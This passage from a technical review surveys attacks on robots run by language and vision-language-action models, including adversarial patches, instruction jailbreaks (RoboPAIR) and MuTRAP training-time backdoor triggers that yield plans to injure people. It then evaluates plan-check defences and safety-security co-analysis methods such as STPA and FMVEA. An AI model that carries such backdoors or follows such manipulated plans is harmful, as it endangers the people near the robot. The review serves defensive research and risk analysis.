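*Hidden in Plain Sight* also demonstrated more than task failure on real hardware. When the researchers put a printed patch in the camera's view, a Franka arm switched to an action they had chosen and then stayed still. It resumed its task when they removed the patch and abandoned the task again when they put the patch back. The attacker therefore controlled what the arm did and when, at least for one action. Since that action ended with the arm still, the demonstration doesn't show that a patch can direct an arm at a person.

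Adding cameras does not necessarily protect a robot against adversarial objects. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested such an object against two vision-language-action models and also checked the attack on a real Aloha robot. An object visible to one camera reduced the success rate by 14.3% to 18.6%, while one visible to three cameras reduced it by 31.2% to 39.9%. Extra cameras help mainly when some of them cannot see the object. The attack was more effective through the wrist cameras than through the overhead camera, probably because the model relies more on the wrist cameras for close work.

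Attackers can also manipulate these models through the written instruction. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes work by Jones and colleagues in which altered text could make common models produce any action within their range, often with a lasting effect. Controlling a model's output does not necessarily cause an injury, but the result leaves little reason to expect that the model itself would prevent a dangerous movement.

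### Triggers hidden during training

A backdoored planner behaves well until a trigger appears in its instructions. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) examines how an attacker could backdoor a planner without altering the main language model. The study comes from Binghamton University and has been accepted for the 2026 robotics conference IROS.

In one scenario, a robot sends its requests to a large model on a central server, and the attacker cannot tamper with the model. To adapt the model to a kitchen or a warehouse, someone trains a small set of extra parameters that are sent with each request. The attacker either does this training or supplies the data for it. Once the robot is in use, anyone who can put a planted trigger into an instruction can make the model produce a harmful plan. The attacker can plant several triggers, so blocking one may not stop the attack.

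The scenario depends on robot makers using language models trained by others. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, says in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) that many robotics companies do not train their own language models and might use one trained by a third party.

The team tested seven open language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on household tasks. With a trigger present, the attack scored between 97.3% and 100%. The score rates the written plan and gives partial credit for each planned step, including harmless ones such as finding a knife. The harmful plan in the main test had three steps, so even a score of 97.3% means that at least 92% of the plans included the step that injures someone.

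Ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor. Without a trigger, the compromised planners almost never produced a harmful step. On six simulated household tasks, the five compromised planners tested had slightly higher average success rates than clean planners, although their results on individual tasks were sometimes much better or much worse. A tester would also be unlikely to set off the attack by chance. In a test with ten triggers, other words activated it at most 2.5% of the time, compared with 71.6% when the team chose the triggers by older methods.

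MuTRAP is the only one of these studies whose main measure is a plan to injure a person. Its hardware evidence is much more limited. A real UR5e arm on a wheeled base carried out a harmful plan with a toy knife and a toy hand, but the paper does not report the number of trials. The demonstration shows that an arm can follow such a plan, but not how often it would succeed or whether a force limit or a scanner would stop the arm if the hand were real. The paper tests no defences and leaves them to future work.

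### Access and evidence compared

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Where researchers showed it | What the main figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboPAIR | A way to give instructions; more knowledge of the system in two of the three cases | Two real robots and a driving model | Harmful actions or plans, some dangerous to people |
| Ordinary hazardous requests | A way to give instructions, and a dangerous object within reach | A real two-armed robot and a simulator | The model's refusals |
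| FreezeVLA | The model's weights and its image feed | Simulators only | The robot stops, so the task fails |
| Printed patch, ROKAE arm | Some internal information, a view of the early part of the task, and a place in the camera's view | A real arm and a simulator | The task fails |
| DURA patch | A place in the camera's view; the weights help but are not essential | A real arm and a simulator | The task fails; the demonstration on the arm shows a chosen action |
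| MuTRAP | Influence over training, then a way to get a trigger into an instruction | Written plans, plus one demonstration on a real arm | Harmful steps in the plan |

Attacks through instructions need the least technical access, but they can still involve preparation. The RoboPAIR team first got the Go2 robot dog to reveal its maker's hidden instructions, then prepared their requests on a separate copy of the language model before reading them to the robot.

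Attacks through the camera often require access to the model's weights. This is much less of an obstacle if the robot maker builds on an open model such as OpenVLA, which anyone can download. The maker's further training would change the weights, and how well an attack developed on the open model works on the robot will depend on how much they change.

### How well the defences hold up

Robust training includes altered inputs in a model's training so that it learns to give the right output despite them. Neither the FreezeVLA study nor the ROKAE study tests a model trained this way, so they give a robot maker no figure to rely on. The nearest evidence is on refusal training, a different defence against a different attack. Sun and colleagues found that models refused much less often when moving an arm than when responding in text. A developer who wants to rely on training would need to measure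 its effect on the robot, with the same cameras and form of control that the customer will use.

Input checks are meant to clean or reject a suspicious image before the model acts on it. Wang, Han and colleagues tested image compression and blurring in simulation. The average attack success rate was 81.0% with no defence, 79.2% with compression and 80.2% with blurring. Using either of these simple measures is therefore little evidence that a robot is safe, though a more elaborate check might do better.

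Plan checks, which examine a planner's proposed steps before the robot carries them out, have more encouraging results. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) compared several plan checks on 70 attacks generated with RoboPAIR. The paper's own method, RuleGraph, checks the instruction, the goal and the plan separately. The researchers then repeated the test with an attacker who could see each defence's internal decisions and adjust the request.

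| Defence | Harmful plans accepted, of 70 | Accepted when the attacker sees the defence's decisions, of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | Not tested |
| One language model judging the whole plan | 3 | 4 |
| RoboGuard | 4 | 7 |
| SafePlan | 2 | 6 |
| RuleGraph | 0 | 0 |

The improvement over no defence is large. The right-hand column matters more for security, since a determined attacker will study the defence. RoboGuard and SafePlan both did noticeably worse there. RoboGuard uses a language model to write formal safety rules for each scene and then enforces them strictly. Every harmful plan that got past it did so because the rules were wrong. In one case, the model wrote a rule against switching an oven off when the danger was leaving it on.

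RuleGraph's zero is a good but limited result. Even if the attacks were a random sample, the 3/*n* rule would allow a true rate as high as about 4%. The attacks also all came from one automated method, and another attacker might do better. RuleGraph accepted all 40 harmless instructions in a separate test, so it does not get its score by refusing everything. On 97 longer instructions, most of which mixed harmless and harmful requests, it handled 83.5% correctly and accepted no harmful plan. The other checks handled fewer than 20% correctly, often because they rejected the harmless part too. All of these tests ended with a written plan that no robot carried out.

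The Binghamton group's detector, PROTEA, is also a plan check. It uses a language model to judge each step while tracking how earlier steps have changed the room. This should help it catch plans whose steps look harmless separately, such as putting medicine in a box and later throwing the box away. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) tested six language models as judges on simulated household plans, some with harmful steps that the team had inserted.

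The results depended heavily on the judge. When the judges read the whole plan at once, without PROTEA's step-by-step method, they caught between 51% and 96% of the harmful plans. With PROTEA, the three weakest judges caught more, while the three stronger ones caught about as many as before and raised more false alarms. With Grok-3-mini, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 93% to 69%. In a real home, where nearly every plan is harmless, an even larger share of the alarms would probably be false, and people tend to switch off a detector that keeps interrupting them.

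PROTEA was not tested on plans from a MuTRAP planner, so its detection rate for that attack, which the same group developed, has not been measured. PROTEA also assumes that the judge is trustworthy. That assumption could be false if the robot maker bought the judge from the supplier that planted the backdoor in the planner.

Plan checks also depend on an accurate description of the room, which Taheri and colleagues supplied to every defence. On a real robot, that description may come from the same cameras an attacker is trying to deceive, and Sun and colleagues' models often misidentified objects even without an attack. A vision-language-action model may produce only numerical movement commands, with no written plan for a judge to read. Feng and colleagues recommend checking both what proposed actions mean and whether they stay within physical limits, and adding hardware safeguards that can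 block an unsafe command regardless of how the model interprets the scene.

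## Methods that analyse accidents and attacks together

A safeguard that blocks unsafe commands is useful only if engineers have worked out which commands are unsafe, and in what circumstances. They do this in a hazard analysis, ideally during design, when changes are easier to make. In a co-analysis, they look for both accidental and deliberate causes of harm, either in a single analysis or in two that exchange results. Most of the published methods are older safety methods extended to include attackers, and they tend to have the same gaps as the originals.

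### STPA, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, starts with how a process is controlled rather than with parts that fail, as traditional hazard analysis does. In Leveson's account, an accident happens when the people and machines in charge of a process fail to keep it within safe limits, and this can happen even if every part works as designed. That makes STPA attractive for learned controllers, because a model can pick up a knife instead of a bottle without any part having failed, and a list of failed parts would omit that error.

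*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to MammoBot, a prototype that supports patients with reduced upper-body strength during breast X-rays. Staff cannot hold these patients in position because of the radiation, so two robot arms do it instead.

STPA has four steps, which Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020) set out in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*:

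1. The analyst lists the losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned cannot accept, and the hazards that would lead to them in the worst surroundings. For MammoBot, the losses would include an injury and an unnecessary dose of radiation.
2. The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands, what obeys them and what feedback comes back. A person can be a controller too. MammoBot's radiographer commands both the arms and the X-ray machine.
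3. For each command, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. Would it be dangerous not to give the command? To give it? To give it too early, too late or in the wrong order? To continue it for too long or stop it too soon? On MammoBot, it is unsafe to trigger the X-ray before the patient's posture is stable.
4. The analyst looks for causes, which STPA calls loss scenarios. Some explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, and others why a machine might not carry out a safe one properly. For the early X-ray, the MammoBot team names a rushed workflow.

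The analyst then turns the results into constraints on the design. For example, MammoBot's X-ray must stay locked until the patient's posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. A tester can check this requirement on the finished machine, and anyone can trace it back to the harm it prevents.

### What the mammography study covers

A team of radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and lawyers analysed MammoBot. They drew an imaging session as a flow chart with eight main steps and examined it with two methods.

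The team first used Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) to look for technical and procedural problems. SHARD relies on guide words, short prompts that each make the analyst consider one kind of deviation. At each step or decision, the team asked what would happen if the robot's service were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. They then used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) only for actions by the radiographer and the patient.

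The team used STPA to identify 35 unsafe control actions, and rated 19 of them as high hazards. They also identified seven common user errors, such as trusting the automation too much, that could occur at any step. After both analyses, the team tightened all 19 of the robot's original requirements and added eight new ones.

Many of the dangers involve no faulty part. A radiographer may accept the robot's reading of the patient's posture before the patient has settled, so the robot plans its movement from a position the patient has left. A patient startled by the arms may move into their path. Training patients would help little with the second problem, since a patient meets the robot only about once every three years. The team instead requires the robot to adapt its speed and force when the patient moves, and to recheck the patient's posture before resuming.

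Stefanakos and colleagues do not consider attackers. The causes they list are all accidental, such as a stray command, corrupt memory or a communication fault. But an attacker could also cause several of the dangers in their tables, including unauthorised arm movements, incorrect safety limits and a stop command that reaches only some of the motors.

Some remedies work better against accidents than against attacks. The team proposes plausibility checks and a cyclic redundancy check to catch incorrect safety limits. A cyclic redundancy check is a number calculated from a file that reveals accidental changes to it, but someone who alters the file on purpose can calculate a new number to match. A digital signature would be harder to fake because it requires a secret key. The hardware emergency stop should also work after an intrusion if it is as independent as the team intends. The four conditions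 for an X-ray would also help against attackers, but less so if one compromised computer reported all of them.

The team presents its results as input to further design and testing, not as proof that MammoBot is safe. The analysis is thorough for a prototype at this stage, but a hospital would need a separate analysis to find out what an intruder could do with the robot.

### Adding an attacker

William Young and Leveson published STPA-Sec, a security version of STPA, in 2013. The analyst follows the same four steps, but identifies vulnerabilities instead of hazards in the first and looks for deliberate causes in the last. Yu and colleagues used it on a car that owners lock and unlock with a phone. One insecure control action they identified was a user sending the wrong command. They said this could happen because someone had altered the phone app to mislead the user, or because the system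 was showing the user a false state of the car. The second cause resembles the false display that Quarta and colleagues produced on a factory arm's handheld panel.

Supporters of STPA-Sec think it is better to start from what must never happen than from a list of possible attackers. Yu and colleagues compare this to strengthening a castle's walls without caring who the enemy is. One constraint can then cover many threats, including some that nobody has thought of. This is a good argument for using the approach on robots. If the packing arm must stay slow whenever somebody is within reach, the constraint is the same whether glare, a printed patch or an intruder might cause a violation. But the designer still has to decide where to enforce it, which requires some idea of what an attacker can reach.

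Yu and colleagues report that Schmittner, Ma and Puschner found that STPA-Sec offers too little guidance on deliberate causes and leaves out data exchanges that are not directly part of controlling the process. It also covers confidentiality poorly. This matters for safety because a leak can be the first stage of a takeover, as with the secret key of Unitree's G1. A diagram limited to movement commands and feedback might have omitted the cloud service that released the key.

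To fill the gap, Yu and colleagues replaced the diagram of commands with a diagram of data flows and analysed the phone-operated car lock both ways. With the new method, they found counterparts to all the causes they had found with STPA-Sec, as well as causes they had missed, such as an attacker using up so much computing power that the lock responds too late. STPA-Sec was better at showing the situation in which a problem would arise, for example during registration or when the user locks the door. The same people invented the new method and performed both analyses, so the comparison is weak evidence that another team would get the same result.

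STPA-SafeSec, which Friedberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, combines STPA and STPA-Sec in one procedure. The analyst writes both safety and security constraints, including some security constraints that do not affect safety, and then maps the abstract control diagram onto the real components.

The mapping is probably the more valuable addition for robots. In a control diagram, a learned controller and a speed limit are separate boxes, even if both run on the same computer. An analyst who draws only this diagram can easily mistake the speed limit for protection against a compromised controller.

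Friedberg and colleagues demonstrated STPA-SafeSec on a microgrid, a small electricity network that can run separately from the main grid. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021), a survey of methods up to 2020, describes STPA-SafeSec as a structured way to discover risks, but one that people who know the system well must still carry out by hand.

### A vehicle's software updates

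An attacker who can install software on a car or a robot may not need any other access. In a second paper, *An STPA-Based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis*, Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020) analysed the part of a car that handles software updates and fault diagnosis, again following the data instead of the commands.

They began with four kinds of loss: death or injury, damage to physical property, damage to non-physical property such as sensitive information, and damage to the environment. They linked these to four hazards. The system might leak information, use altered data without noticing, fail to complete its task or work with a device whose identity it has not checked. They then went through each function and asked how it could behave insecurely and why. They found 17 insecure behaviours and 23 loss scenarios:

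| Function | Insecure behaviours | Loss scenarios | An example of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking incoming data | 4 | 5 | Somebody bypasses the check, and the system reports the data as good |
| Converting, unpacking and packing data | 3 | 4 | A malicious program changes the data |
| Sending data through the car's network | 5 | 6 | Somebody alters the data on the way |
| Carrying out the requested service | 5 | 8 | The car acts on data from an unauthenticated source |

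Yu and colleagues derive two constraints for the bypassed check. Nobody must be able to bypass the check, and if somebody does, the system must detect the bypass and abort. The first constraint only restates the problem. The second is more useful because it gives the designer something to build that still helps after the first defence has failed.

The totals are less precise than they look because they depend on how the analyst groups scenarios. An attacker using up computing power appears three times among the 23 scenarios, once for each of three functions. An analyst who counted these as one would report 21 scenarios and miss nothing. It is therefore risky to judge a method by how many dangers it finds, although researchers often do.

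The analysts also decide early on to link the hazard of failing to complete a task only to non-physical losses, such as a dissatisfied user, so their analysis never treats a late or failed update as a possible cause of injury. That may be reasonable for a parked car, but it would be wrong for a robot whose task was to stop. They offer their list of losses and hazards as a general guideline for particular systems of this kind, and someone who used it for another machine could adopt the assumption without noticing.

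Yu and colleagues also assume that everything works properly unless somebody interferes, which excludes design mistakes and random hardware failures. The MammoBot team included accidental causes but left out attacks. Both teams used a form of STPA, but neither covered both accidents and attacks, as a co-analysis should.

### FMVEA and CHASSIS

Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis (FMVEA) extends failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers have used for decades. In the older method, engineers divide a machine into components, identify how each could fail and trace the effects on the whole system. With FMVEA, they also identify how an attacker could make each component misbehave and the vulnerability that would allow it.

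The analyst gets a table that lists accidents and attacks together, usually with ratings of severity and likelihood. For the packing arm, one row for the laser scanner might describe dust on the lens, and another might describe someone on the factory network sending a false message that the area is clear. In both cases, the arm ends up running at full speed beside a worker.

The table is easy to review, but an analyst who works through one component at a time can overlook an attack that combines several minor flaws, or an accident in which every component works as intended. The table is also less useful for a learned controller, because "outputs the wrong target position" covers nearly everything that can go wrong with it and the row gives little information about when this would happen.

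In Combined Harm Assessment of Safety and Security for Information Systems (CHASSIS), analysts first describe how people normally use the system, with sequence diagrams that show what people and components send each other and in what order. They then go through these descriptions again and ask how each step could cause harm, by accident or on purpose. They describe harmful uses as misuse cases, which take the same form as the descriptions of normal use. From the misuse cases and the altered sequence diagrams, the analysts write safety and security requirements.

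Published comparisons suggest that the methods suit different stages of a project. Yu and colleagues summarise a study in which Schmittner and colleagues used both FMVEA and CHASSIS on automotive systems. CHASSIS suited early, high-level design and relied heavily on expert knowledge, while FMVEA worked better later, once a detailed model of the system existed. Wei and Madnick compared STPA-Sec with CHASSIS on over-the-air software updates for cars. They found more hazards with STPA-Sec, but CHASSIS was better for following information from its creation to its deletion.

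| Method | What the analyst starts with | What comes out | What the analyst may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Losses, and a diagram of commands and feedback | Unsafe control actions, their causes and design constraints | Deliberate causes |
| STPA-Sec | The same, with vulnerabilities in place of hazards | Insecure control actions, their causes and constraints | Leaks, and data exchanges outside the control loop |
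| STPA-SafeSec | A control diagram and a map of the real components | Safety and security constraints, with causes | How the constraints affect one another, since the method has no notation for this |
| FMVEA | A detailed design, divided into components | A table of failures and attacks with their effects | Combinations, and harm without a faulty component |
| CHASSIS | Descriptions of normal use | Misuse cases and requirements | Misuse that the experts do not think of |

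There is no settled way to categorise these methods. Researchers usually divide methods into bottom-up ones, which start from components, and top-down ones, which start from the whole system. Yu and two colleagues call CHASSIS bottom-up in their paper on the car lock, but group it with STPA as a system-based method in their paper on updates.

### When a safety measure affects security

A long list of hazards and threats does not tell a designer what to do when the remedy for one makes another worse. Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues (2015), in *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems*, reviewed methods for industrial plants and distinguished four relations between safety and security requirements, which Kolb and colleagues later defined more precisely:

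- **Conditional dependency:** one requirement cannot hold without the other. A speed limit protects the worker at the packing bench only as long as nobody can change its setting without permission.
- **Mutual reinforcement:** a measure for one also helps the other. A locked cabinet around a robot's controller keeps intruders away from its ports and keeps workers away from live electrical parts.
- **Antagonism:** the requirements conflict. A password on an emergency control keeps out people who should not use it, and delays the bystander who needs it in the next second.
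- **Independence:** neither affects the other. Soft padding on a robot arm and encryption of the factory's customer records can usually be designed separately.

The first relation matters most for a safety case, because it shows which safety claims an attacker can undermine. The third requires a decision, and the best answer is often to split the function. For example, many machines let anyone stop them but let only an authorised person restart them. This works well for a button on the machine but less well for a stop command sent by radio, as the Vision 60 showed, because "anyone" then includes people who cannot see what the robot is doing.

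A formal model can expose a conflict that two separate lists would hide. Kolb and colleagues use the standard example of a door that must open in a fire and stay shut during a burglary. Let *f* = 1 mean that there is a fire, *b* = 1 that there is a burglary and *d* = 1 that the door is open. The two requirements are:

- if *f* = 1, then *d* = 1
- if *b* = 1, then *d* = 0

Each is sensible by itself, but together they can hold only if *f* = 0 or *b* = 0, which means that a fire and a burglary must never happen at the same time. Kolb and colleagues reached this condition when they wrote the example in Event-B, a mathematical language for specifying systems, and point out that the condition is unrealistic.

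Kolb and colleagues mention attackers who set off a fire alarm to release a lock. A safety engineer would overlook this kind of attack if they accepted the condition because fires and burglaries are both rare and should coincide far more rarely. For the same reason, nobody should dismiss a conflict between a robot's safety and security requirements because the two situations seldom occur together by chance.

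Kolb and colleagues surveyed 14 modelling methods, including several that combine fault trees with attack trees. None introduced a new way to represent how safety and security affect each other. Five could express all four relations, but they did so with general tools, such as logical negation, that users had to adapt. Kolb and colleagues conclude that researchers still understand the relations poorly. They also note that reinforcement often works in only one direction, so calling it "mutual" can be misleading.

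### One analysis or two

*Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) describes a framework in which safety and security specialists keep their own methods but meet at agreed synchronisation points to exchange information and settle conflicts. This makes better use of scarce expertise than asking everyone to learn one combined method, but each group has to know in advance what it will need from the other.

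The robot welding cell in the same chapter shows what the safety group might bring to such a meeting. A worker outside the cell exchanges parts with the robot through a shared area. If both use the area at once, the robot must stop and may resume only after the worker has left. If the worker walks into the cell, the welding machine must switch off and the robot must adjust its speed to its distance from the worker. Each rule depends on a sensor detecting the worker and a message reaching the right machine. The security group would need to know this because neither the sensor nor the message would look especially valuable on an ordinary list of company assets.

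A simpler arrangement puts security first. Gleirscher and colleagues cite IEC TR 63069, a technical report for industrial control systems that recommends creating a security perimeter and doing the safety analysis inside it. Safety engineers can then treat everything within the perimeter as protected. This is reasonable for a conventional machine if the perimeter holds. It suits a learned controller less well, because the robot needs camera images and spoken instructions from outside the perimeter, and those images can include a printed patch designed to mislead the controller.

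### Extensions to learned components

A learned controller may make a dangerous movement because of training data collected a year earlier. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. According to its table, 29 of them modelled only the finished system in use. Five of the 31 covered security. Only two, both about autonomous vehicles, covered security and development.

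An analysis that starts with the finished robot leaves out the source of a backdoor such as MuTRAP's, because the attacker plants it during training. The analyst can write down "the planner produces a harmful plan", but the diagram has no place for the supplier who caused it.

Qi and colleagues propose an extension called DeepSTPA, which adds the stages of development to the control diagram, from preparing the data or simulator through training and evaluation to deployment. It treats developers as controllers whose decisions can be unsafe. It also represents the model's internal layers as separate functions.

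DeepSTPA was tried on an automatic emergency brake that learns by trial and error in simulation, guided by a reward function, a formula that scores the model's behaviour during training. In an ordinary STPA, the analyst would find that the model might fail to give the correct braking signal. With DeepSTPA, the analyst could trace this failure to a developer who left a secondary goal out of the reward function or chose the wrong training settings. The analysis also identified a possible cause inside the model, where an image-processing layer might be too coarse to pick up important details.

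Adding the development stages is an improvement, and an analyst could use the larger diagram to ask who might tamper with each stage. Qi and colleagues do not ask this in the braking example, where the development problems are unintentional.

The layer-by-layer analysis is less convincing. It leads to recommendations that are already standard practice in machine learning, such as more varied training data and a better balance between trying new actions and repeating successful ones. A developer could follow all of them and still have a model that fails to brake. MammoBot's rule that the X-ray stays locked until four conditions hold is far easier to test, because it doesn't depend on what a model has learned. The comparison with ordinary STPA is the researchers' own assessment. They rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive and STPA as partial at finding hazards and causes, but rate DeepSTPA as slower,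 more expensive and harder to use.

### How much depends on the analyst

All of these methods organise analysts' thinking but rely on the analysts for knowledge. Gleirscher and colleagues consider this the main limitation of structured risk analysis, whose outcome is "only as good as the analyst performing the analysis". Guide words help by prompting an expert to consider, for example, a command that arrives late as well as one that is wrong. Yu and colleagues think guide words reduce the dependence on personal experience, but accept that nobody can prove a security analysis complete.

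Learned controllers make it harder for analysts to identify all the possible causes of harm, because few people know functional safety, network security and machine learning equally well. An analyst who has never seen a printed patch redirect a robot arm will probably not list one as a cause, and someone who knows only about patches may overlook a compromised cloud account.

There is little good evidence on which method works best. A controlled study would give the same robot to several teams, assign them different methods and compare what they found with flaws the organisers already knew about. Most of the comparisons here are case studies, and in the car-lock study one group of analysts used both methods. Yu and colleagues say this may have influenced their results and that they want to repeat the work with different groups.

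Kolb and colleagues found no large case study that covers safety and security together, although many exist for each separately. The two examples they give for the STPA family had six and ten components. A humanoid with a learned controller, a phone app and a cloud service has many more, so a method that works by hand on ten components may become unmanageable for a system that size.

In *Model-driven Engineering of Safety and Security Systems*, Mashkoor, Egyed and Wille (2020) reached a similar conclusion from a broader search. They selected 95 publications from 1992 to 2018 and found many methods in use but no clear favourite. Seven of the publications used STPA, one of its security versions or the accident model behind them. Thirty-three focused on requirements and only three on testing. These surveys stop in 2018 and 2020, so newer work may have filled some of the gaps. From this literature,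 though, a robot maker would have little basis for choosing a method beyond its staff's experience and the stage of its design.

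## Estimating how likely an attack is

A co-analysis of the packing arm might list a hundred ways in which the worker could get hurt, some accidental and some deliberate. Engineers can't deal with all of them at once, so they rank them, usually by severity and likelihood. They can look up a failure rate for a worn bearing, but no table gives the likelihood that a dismissed employee will attack the arm from a laptop. Many published methods give the attack a score or a probability anyway, and then treat it much like a fault.

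### Rating the effort an attack takes

Carmakers rate accidental hazards by assigning each one an Automotive Safety Integrity Level. The higher the level, the stricter the requirements for the parts that prevent the hazard. In *SAHARA* (Security-Aware Hazard and Risk Analysis), Macher, Sporer and colleagues (2015) extended this procedure to attacks.

*Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for assessing accidental hazards and attacks together. The analysts rate the accidental hazards as usual and give each a safety goal and a safe state. They then use STRIDE, a checklist of general attack types such as tampering with data or blocking a service, to look for attacks. They rate each attack in three ways and combine the ratings into a security level. Finally, they pass the attacks that could violate a safety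 goal to the safety engineers.

The right-hand column below applies the ratings to an attack that raises the packing arm's speed limit.

| SAHARA's rating | What it measures | On the packing arm |
|---|---|---|
| Required resources (R) | The tools the attacker needs | A laptop and access to the factory network |
| Required know-how (K) | What the attacker must know | Where the arm stores the setting and how to change it |
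| Threat criticality (T) | How serious the effect is | The arm could hit the worker at full speed, so the top rating |
| Security level (SecL) | R, K and T combined | Higher if the tools are ordinary and the knowledge is easy to get |

The security level helps designers decide how many countermeasures to use against an attack. Macher and colleagues present it as a way to classify the probability of a threat, but R and K measure difficulty. Probability also depends on motive, since a government may want a difficult attack enough to carry it out, and even an easy attack may never happen if nobody has a reason to attempt it.

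SAHARA's rule for involving the safety engineers avoids this problem because it sends them every attack with a criticality above 2, whatever its R and K. A team that overestimates the know-how an attack requires may give the arm too few countermeasures, but the safety engineers will still see the attack if its criticality is above 2.

The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, doesn't prescribe a rating scheme. In *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis, Risk Assessment and Design Patterns*, Dobaj, Ekert and colleagues (2021) name SAHARA as one option but use a related method, HEAVENS, for a car's steering unit. One threat they consider is somebody tampering with the steering angle that the driver-assistance computer requests. They rate each threat's impact and the likelihood of a successful attack, then combine the two ratings into one level.

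*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), for example, gives a threat with high feasibility and serious impact a 5, the highest risk level, and the level falls as either one decreases. A serious threat that is hard to carry out can therefore get a similar risk level to a moderate one that is easy. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) points out that the standard doesn't define what the values mean or how to assign them. Two teams could therefore follow it and rate the same attack differently.

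These levels are ranks, so level 4 does not mean twice as much risk as level 2. Some methods still do arithmetic with ranks. In FMVEA, which lists failures and attacks in one table, the analyst adds up ratings for the attacker's motivation and capabilities and for how reachable and unusual the system is, then treats the sum as the attack's probability and multiplies it by the severity. The result may help to sort a long list, but equal scores are not evidence that an attack and a fault are equally risky.

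Risk rankings can be wrong even when they involve no arithmetic. According to *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, a low/medium/high matrix can reverse the true order of risks when the least likely events do the most harm, and can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Attacks on robots may well follow this pattern, with many that spy on or annoy people and very few that injure them.

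### Trees that combine faults and attacks

A fault tree has an accident at the top and works down to the events that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that one is enough. If two events are independent and have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the gates give:

- AND: *p*₁ × *p*₂
- OR: 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

An attack tree breaks down an attacker's goal in the same way. To make an attack-fault tree, the analyst uses OR gates to add attacks to a fault tree wherever an attack could cause the same failure.

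On the packing arm, the accident at the top might be a fast movement while the worker is within reach. The accident requires a fast command from the learned controller AND a failure of the speed limit. The controller might give the command by mistake OR because an attacker has misled it. The speed limit might fail because the scanner is faulty OR because someone has raised the setting.

The analyst can then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that cause the accident. This tree has four, each with two events, such as a mistaken command and a faulty scanner. But suppose an attacker who takes over the host computer can both send the command and raise the setting. The takeover is then a cut set by itself, so the design has a single point of failure. Finding a serious weakness like this without estimating any probabilities is probably the best use of such a tree in analyzing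 attacks.

Published methods differ in how they handle the numbers. Chockalingam and colleagues describe one from 2013 that keeps faults and attacks separate. A cut set made up of faults gets a probability, one made up of attacks gets a rating, and a mixed one gets both. For example, a misled controller combined with a faulty scanner might be scored (0.001, high). This avoids inventing a probability for the attack, but the engineer can't tell whether (0.001, medium) is worse than (0.0001, high).

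A 2009 method calculates a single probability for the accident, so the analyst needs a probability for every attack step. SESAME's *Safety-Security Co-Engineering Framework* (2022), from a European project on teams of robots, also applies the same risk estimate to faults and attacks.

*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) combines attack-tree results with component failures. Its testbed at Qatar University consists of a simulated chemical reactor and a real industrial control system. One computer, the control system, runs the reactor, and another, the safety system, shuts the inlet valve if the tank is about to overflow. The paper estimates a 3.3% probability that a direct attack on the control system would succeed and a 28% probability that an attacker could get from the safety system into the control system.

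The 28% looks too high even with the team's own inputs. The attacker has to meet two conditions, each with a probability of 0.5, and succeed in at least one of three ways, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.125. The exact published figure, 0.2813, results from adding the probabilities of the three ways, but they sum to 1.125, and no probability can exceed 1. Combining them with the OR formula gives an overall probability of about 0.20.

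The inputs are rough too. The team based them on its own penetration testing and a public vulnerability database, and 13 of the 16 step probabilities are either 0.1 or 0.5. These inputs are far too imprecise to justify a result with four decimal places.

### Multiplying layers of protection

Engineers in the chemical industry often use layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, to decide how reliable a safety system must be. They take the frequency of an initiating event, *λ*, and multiply it by the probability that each protective layer fails:

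expected accidents per year = *λ* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …

In the reactor study, the control system breaks down once in ten years. The dike around the tank fails to contain an overflow one time in 100, and the operators fail to step in one time in ten. That gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one accident in 10,000 years. The target is one in a million years, because an overflow could kill two or more people. The safety system therefore has to reduce this risk by a factor of 100. Including the other initiating events raises the required factor to 113.

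The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. That is a reasonable assumption for physical faults here, because designers normally give the control system and the safety system separate sensors, computers, valves and power supplies. But the two computers exchange data, and the safety system trusts the control system, so an attacker who takes over the control system may be able to reach the safety system through that link.

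Cyber LOPA adds this route to the calculation. Let *a* be the probability that a direct attack on the safety system succeeds, *c* the probability that a direct attack on the control system succeeds, and *b* the probability that an attacker can get from the control system into the safety system. The probability that an attacker compromises the safety system is then:

*a* + *cb* − *acb*

This is an OR gate with two routes. Tantawy and colleagues also add a successful attack on the control system as an initiating event, once in 100 years. With their numbers, the probability *p* that the safety system fails physically when needed must satisfy:

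*p* ≤ [1 − 148.68*a* − 7.6*b*(1 − *a*)] / [117(1 − *a*) − 7.6*b*(1 − *a*)]

The required risk reduction factor is 1/*p* at that limit.

| What the engineer assumes | Required factor |
|---|---|
| No attack on either system succeeds | 113 |
| Attackers may get into the control system but never the safety system (*a* = *b* = 0) | 117 |
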